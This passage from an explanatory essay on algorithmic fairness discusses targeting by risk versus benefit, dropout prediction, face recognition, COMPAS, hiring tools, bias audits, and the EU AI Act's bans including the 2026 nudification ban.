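Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to drop out because they plan to move to another city. Tutoring would do little for this student, but it might prevent another who is failing classes from dropping out. Suppose a school can tutor 100 of the following 300 students, and that tutoring never causes anyone to drop out.

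| Group of 100 students | Would drop out without tutoring | Would drop out with tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to move | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Failing classes | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Sometimes absent | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Tutoring the group at highest risk prevents 2 dropouts, while tutoring the students who are failing classes prevents 25. A perfect predictor of dropping out would identify the 150 students who would leave without tutoring, but not which 32 of them tutoring would keep. If the school picked 100 of the 150 at random, it would prevent about 21 dropouts. The school would therefore prevent slightly more dropouts with rough information about who benefits than with perfect information about who is at risk.

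Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that scored people on unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need the benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. The model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. More accurate predictions would not have directed the services to people who would gain more from them.

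There are still reasons to choose people by risk. A society may want to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without tutoring. Choosing people by estimated benefit can raise its own questions of fairness. In data from Cook County, Illinois, supervised release appeared to prevent more missed court dates among white non-Hispanic defendants than among Black or white Hispanic defendants. Using estimated benefit there could change the racial mix of those under supervision, which can mean either support or electronic monitoring.

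Better estimates also don't help if staff ignore them. In one large pilot, caseworkers could see which employment programme was likely to help each jobseeker most, but largely ignored the recommendations.

### Better predictions or more places?

Evidence on real dropout tools is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that Wisconsin schools receive a list twice a year that marks each pupil green, yellow or red for the risk of not graduating on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined nearly a decade of Wisconsin data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found little or no effect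 on graduation.

Perdomo told The Markup that in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, data about whole schools or districts would predict dropout as reliably as data about individual pupils. It would also be easier to act on, since the state could direct money or teacher training to the schools that need it. When the study appeared at a conference in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues questioned how much individual predictions add where inequality largely determines the outcome.

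An agency with limited money may also have to choose between improving its predictions and helping more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with a ratio:

PAR = (gain from wider access) / (gain from better prediction)

The gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. The agency should widen access if PAR is greater than the cost of widening access divided by the cost of improving the predictions.

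Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of the population and can screen that many people. We can calculate the results in the simplest version of the model, where outcomes and errors follow a bell curve.

| | Share of population screened | Variation explained by the model | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| Wider access | 30% | 25% | 58% |
| Better prediction | 20% | 35% | 49% |

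The ratio here is about 2.5, so the agency should screen more people unless that costs more than about 2.5 times as much as the better model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Most existing systems explain around 20% of it, and in that range wider access usually helps more than better prediction. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern.

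*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) gives an intuitive reason. If help does most people some good, it is better to help two people than to search carefully for the one who would gain most. This holds only if the help is mostly harmless. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That may be reasonable for job advice, but it would be badly wrong for jail or a child protection investigation.

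### Asking the question before building

Coston and colleagues, who proposed asking what an oracle should predict, want organisations to decide whether a model is suitable before building it. They argue that many ethics checklists assume a system will go ahead, because the checklists ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release. Their questions cover the decision, the target, the inputs and the people in the data. The people in a model's data can differ from the people it will be used to assess. In consumer lending, for example, gaps between groups were smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants. Coston and colleagues offer the questions only as an outline for others to develop with the people who would use them.

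An organisation's own decisions can affect the outcome it wants to predict. A child protection investigation, for example, may lead to services that make a child safer. If the child then comes to no further harm, a model trained on the agency's records may rate similar families as low-risk, and the agency may stop investigating the kind of families it had been helping.

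## Are there purposes that no implementation can make acceptable?

A model may be well suited to a decision that no one should be making. Some critics think certain systems have purposes so bad that making them fairer only distributes the wrong more evenly. Others reply that partial improvements help people now, and that the human process a system replaces may be worse.

### Spreading a wrong evenly

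*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) presents the bluntest version of the criticism as satire. It imitates a research paper about a fictional company that turns elderly people into food. One program searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, another picks out those who look older than 60, and drones collect them. The researchers in the story test the system on 900 photographs and find it biased. It selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) but only 11.2% of African American cisgender women and 1.1% of white non-binary people. After the company adds data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all 30 groups are between 41.2% and 56.9%.

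No group's rate fell. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, while the unweighted average across the groups rose from 9% to about 50%, so this is levelling down.

The company also becomes accountable and transparent. People chosen for mulching have ten seconds to object and receive a list of the variables behind the decision, such as how many birthday cards they got. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and the company offers to replace a wrongly mulched grandparent with another elderly person at a discount. Near the end, Keyes and colleagues explain that the imaginary researchers in their satire treat every moral failing as "a question of implementation" and never ask whether killing old people is wrong. A perfect model would not help, because it would correctly select every lonely person over 60 to be killed.

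A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), applies the joke to language models trained to respect many different values. Its imaginary product adapts to each society's preferences about whom to mulch, which may be the elderly in one society and women or immigrants in another.

The satire works because readers already agree that killing people for food is wrong. It shows that a system can be fair, accountable and transparent and still be monstrous, but it doesn't help readers decide which real systems have unacceptable purposes.

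Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, use real businesses to make this argument. They say Uber designs its matching of drivers with passengers to maximise profit and minimise drivers' pay, so adjusting it to give drivers of every race and sex similar wages would only spread low pay more equally. Suppose one group of drivers earns $14 an hour and an equally large group earns $10. If a fairness rule moves everyone to $12, the gap disappears but the company's wage bill stays the same. Similarly, a lender could distribute sub-prime loans (expensive loans for people with poor credit) fairly between groups without asking whether the loans benefit borrowers.

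The problems in these examples are easier to fix than the one in the satire. Few people object to matching drivers with passengers, or to lending. The objection is to what the company maximises while doing it, and a different target or a legal minimum wage could resolve much of that. Under the oracle test, the fault in the Uber example lies in the target, whereas the satire's aim is itself wrong.

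A company will change a target only if it wants to. Overdorf and colleagues criticise engineers for treating harmful objectives as accidents, when a company may have chosen them deliberately. The people harmed may not be the company's customers. The navigation app Waze could share good routes fairly among its users and still send heavy traffic down streets whose residents have never installed it. Overdorf and colleagues want regulation, taxes and democratic control to make companies account for such harms. Where those are missing, they propose tools that help outsiders resist. Some residents have reported road closures to make Waze send drivers elsewhere, and some Uber drivers have switched off their apps together to force prices up. These tactics can also relocate harm, since diverted traffic ends up on other streets.

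### When better face recognition does more harm

Companies have narrowed the error gaps in face recognition, but some objections apply even to a program that makes no errors. *Facial Recognition* (2020), a study of public attitudes in several countries, reports the concern that police use of the technology could end anonymity in public and so endanger free speech. Suppose police film a demonstration, and their program can identify 90% of the white marchers and 70% of the Black ones. Raising both figures to 100% would remove the gap, but it would also let the police identify everyone who marched, so for people worried about anonymity, each improvement in accuracy makes the harm worse.

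Some governments have used surveillance technology, or could use it, against particular groups. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations abandon algorithms, lists a United Nations assessment of concerns about police use of face recognition to track Uyghurs in China's Xinjiang region. It also describes protests by human rights organisations and local politicians in Uganda against a transport monitoring system that could track political opponents as well as criminals. This dual use shows why critics may distrust a promise to use such a system only for good purposes.

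*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) argues that in every documented deployment of face recognition, the people under most surveillance are not the people who decide whether to use it. Changing the training data or the threshold would not alter that, and the paper calls for abolition instead of fairer surveillance. In principle, a city could let the affected neighbourhoods decide, so this is partly an objection to how authorities adopt the technology. The paper also acknowledges supporters' claims that face recognition can find missing children, identify violent criminals and prevent terrorist attacks. But a program accurate enough to find a missing child in a crowd can also find a dissident, so engineers cannot allow one use and prevent the other by adjusting accuracy.

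*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recommends banning programs meant to infer character or emotion from a face, arguing that they rest on questionable science. If faces do not reveal the trait in question, training cannot make a model detect it. The paper would accept strict legal safeguards instead of a ban for programs that identify or verify a person, although Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other groups have called for a wider ban.

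### Would COMPAS be just without a racial disparity?

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that most of the moral debate over the COMPAS risk scores would remain unresolved even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in them.

A court that jails people before trial because of their predicted risk is trying to prevent future crimes rather than punish past ones. Critics say this fails to respect defendants as people who can choose to obey the law, an objection that applies equally to defendants of every race. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Jailing many people from one neighbourhood harms their families and neighbours, and using risk scores may distract from deeper reform of the courts. Equal error rates would not resolve any of these objections. Narayanan says the argument over disparities has crowded out this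 debate, but does not say whether pretrial detention is just.

Narayanan suggests several reasons why disparities came to dominate. Computer scientists can state them as neat mathematical problems, and lawyers can apply existing discrimination law to them. Unequal error rates also provoke more public anger than a missing right of appeal. Companies find a technical adjustment less threatening than a demand for reform, and campaigners hope that technical language will let them avoid a political fight.

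Narayanan thinks that last hope is mistaken. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the chosen areas. People can find a definition of fairness to support almost any view of how far Amazon should have corrected this disparity. Narayanan considers the choice political and thinks the public has to make it. He warns that people will resist a solution they find unacceptable, however well philosophers defend it.

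### "A bandage for a bandage"

Many employers cannot tell who will do a job well. Some buy software to screen applicants, and the vendor has the software audited for bias. Narayanan calls fixing the software's fairness "a bandage for a bandage" because he thinks the software covers up a broken hiring process and the audit covers up a flaw in the software.

Vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product can identify good workers. Some products score applicants on recorded video interviews, or on games such as deciding when to pop a virtual balloon. When journalists tested Retorio, a video analysis tool, it gave the same applicant a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A program that scored people at random would, on average, select the same share of every group, so a bias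 test alone cannot detect a tool that does not work.

Narayanan considers such a screening tool harmful even if it treats every group alike, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will please it. Shop and call centre workers often have to do this, while the engineers and psychologists who build the tools seldom do. Fairness measures do not detect this disparity between occupations because they compare people who face the same tool. However, a tool that identified good workers would answer much of this criticism. The criticism therefore applies mainly to selling software that may not work, and does not show that automated screening is wrong in principle.

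Narayanan credits the campaign for fairness with some successes, including Meta's correction to housing ads and changes to a British police tool that raised concerns about flagging too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan also cites a CV-screening program that Amazon scrapped after finding that it was biased against women. Because Amazon ended the project, this is a success for public scrutiny but hardly for design.

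### Redesigning the institution

Narayanan would study the software, the staff and the rules together as an "algorithmic bureaucracy", rather than treat fairness as a property of software. The reforms would cover how an organisation sets its goals, weighs costs and benefits, and handles individual cases.

Machine learning requires someone to state the goals in advance. In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot do this well, because they discover how much they value one thing against another only by comparing actual policies. Narayanan therefore suggests setting goals while building and testing a model. The managers of the imaginary welfare office may not know how much worse a missed error is than a needless check. But they may be able to choose between 180 needless checks with 40 missed errors and 60 of each. If they prefer the second option, they are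 treating a missed error as less than six times as bad as a needless check. Narayanan also wants the result to reflect a compromise between the people affected, in a form the public can understand.

Organisations could also count costs that they now ignore. A slightly more accurate model may not be worth having if its decisions are so hard to explain that staff spend far more time on appeals. Narayanan accepts that such calculations can mislead, because freedom has no market price.

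Finally, the effects of a score depend on what staff do with it. Suppose that after a state introduces risk scores, judges in a rural county release 20 percentage points more defendants and judges in a city release 5 points more. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants are in the rural county, the release rate rises by 17 points for white defendants and 8 points for Black defendants, even though each judge treats the two groups alike. Research that Narayanan cites found this kind of pattern in Kentucky. The cause was that judges in different places responded differently to the scores, which retraining the model would not have addressed.

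People also need to be able to correct mistakes. In the Netherlands, authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Narayanan imagines software that could explain its decisions, accept corrected records and pass unusual cases to a person, but in 2025 he judged that it was not close. Until it exists, he thinks predictive tools should support human decisions, not replace them.

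These reforms would help with welfare or bail, where most people accept that someone has to make the decision, but they cannot make every purpose acceptable. The mulching company's purpose is unacceptable even though the company explains its decisions and hears appeals. Narayanan's demand for public goals might expose such a company, but people would still have to refuse to let it operate.

### The case for partial fixes

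In *What About Applied Fairness?*, Sylvester and Raff (2018) argue that "some fairness is better than no fairness". Many developers do nothing about fairness, so Sylvester and Raff would welcome any reasonable measure, even one they would not have chosen. A team that has adopted one measure can improve on it later, but public attacks on companies for choosing the wrong one may discourage others from trying. Sylvester and Raff think this happened with COMPAS, whose developer they believe had made an honest effort.

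Sylvester and Raff also compare software with the people it replaces. An imperfect system may be fairer than a human process, and an agency can measure, record and inspect its behaviour more easily. Waiting for a perfect system can do harm. They give the example of self-driving cars, which some people want to delay until engineers decide whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Human drivers have no answer to that question either, and people would die because of any delay to a much safer car.

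This is a good argument against endless disputes over which fairness measure to use. But Sylvester and Raff mostly assume that the system does something worth doing. In the Uber example, drivers who earned $10 an hour immediately earn $2 more, and it would be hard to tell them to wait for a better economic system. In the satire, however, the fairness fix causes more deaths. A partial fix therefore has to reduce the harm that people object to, and a smaller gap between groups does not guarantee that.

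The comparison with human decisions matters most when an organisation would keep making the same kind of decisions without the software. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own, and a court that stops using risk scores will still jail people whom a judge considers dangerous. Someone who objects only to unequal errors should prefer whichever process makes fewer of them. But if the objection is to jailing people for future crimes, it has to extend to the practice itself, whether a judge or a model makes the prediction. Keyes and colleagues similarly suggest opposing any machine for mashing grandmothers, "whether it is driven by an algorithm or a human".

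The main reply to Sylvester and Raff is that small fixes make a bad system respectable and so delay its end. Narayanan thinks hiring companies have used bias audits in this way, but grants that the general claim is "hard to test empirically". Testing it would require knowing whether reform would have come sooner without the fix. Public anger about bias can also help a campaign against a whole system. With so little evidence, a speculative delay is a weak reason to deny people an improvement they would notice today, unless the fix is also the seller's main argument for keeping the system.

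### Where European law draws the line

A regulator can punish one company for how it used a technology. In 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses for everyone. It allows systems it classes as high-risk but sets rules for their design.

The AI Act, whose current text is given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans some uses of AI no matter how accurate the system is or how equally it treats people. Nobody may build a face recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or infer people's sexual orientation or political opinions from their faces. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans using only profiling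 or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

The AI Act's rules on police use of live face recognition in public are less absolute. They generally ban it, but make exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in specified serious crimes. Police normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. Legislators therefore accepted some arguments from both supporters and critics. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, so it would not by itself stop police from identifying marchers the next day. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

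High-risk systems are legal if their makers meet duties such as checking the data for bias and managing risks. But the rules on risk management cover only risks that a maker can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. A harm that comes from the purpose itself may fall outside these rules. Makers must also test whether a system works for its "intended purpose", which takes that purpose as given. Other provisions go a little further by requiring makers to document their assumptions about what the data measure, which could draw attention to a poor proxy such as healthcare cost, and by requiring that any remaining risk be acceptable.

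A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, changed both parts of the law (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*). It added a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudification", which means using AI to make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

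The ban in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) combines a rule about purpose with a rule about design. A company may not sell an app intended to undress people in photographs without their consent, however well it works. The ban covers only realistic images, so making crude results more lifelike can bring an app within it. A general image generator has a legitimate purpose, so it breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards mentioned include training a model to refuse such requests and filtering its output. An app for making intimate images of adults can remain legal if it reliably obtains the consent of the person shown.

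The same amendments postponed the design duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the law, such as screening job applicants, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blame delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Until those duties begin, Europe's bans on unacceptable purposes are in force, but most of the AI Act's rules for making acceptable ones safer and fairer are not.

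### Do bias audits examine the objective?

Bias audits usually don't assess whether a system's purpose is acceptable. New York City requires them for certain automated hiring tools. The audits compare how often a tool selects or favours people of each sex and race. The employer has already decided what the tool should look for, and the audit does not require evidence that the tool finds good workers.

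Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that starts after an organisation has chosen its objective may make an unequal policy look respectable. They call this "bias laundering". Someone makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and the public then sees it with an auditor's approval. Their main example is the hospital tool that predicted cost instead of illness.

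They propose that audits also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains and who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision. At the welfare office, managers would have to answer the first question by explaining why they chose recorded errors as the target and whether they had considered rewriting the confusing form. To answer the third, auditors would count the hours that applicants spend gathering bank statements, which are not included in the office's budget.

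Some existing frameworks cover part of this. NIST, the American standards institute, asks organisations in its voluntary framework to decide whether an AI system is appropriate before they go ahead. The AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve the people affected "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu want those people to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. They point out that some frameworks require documents without establishing who has the authority to challenge the system's purpose.

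The authority to stop a project matters more than the questions asked about it. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to drop some features of Smart Check, but when it objected to the whole project, the city went ahead anyway.
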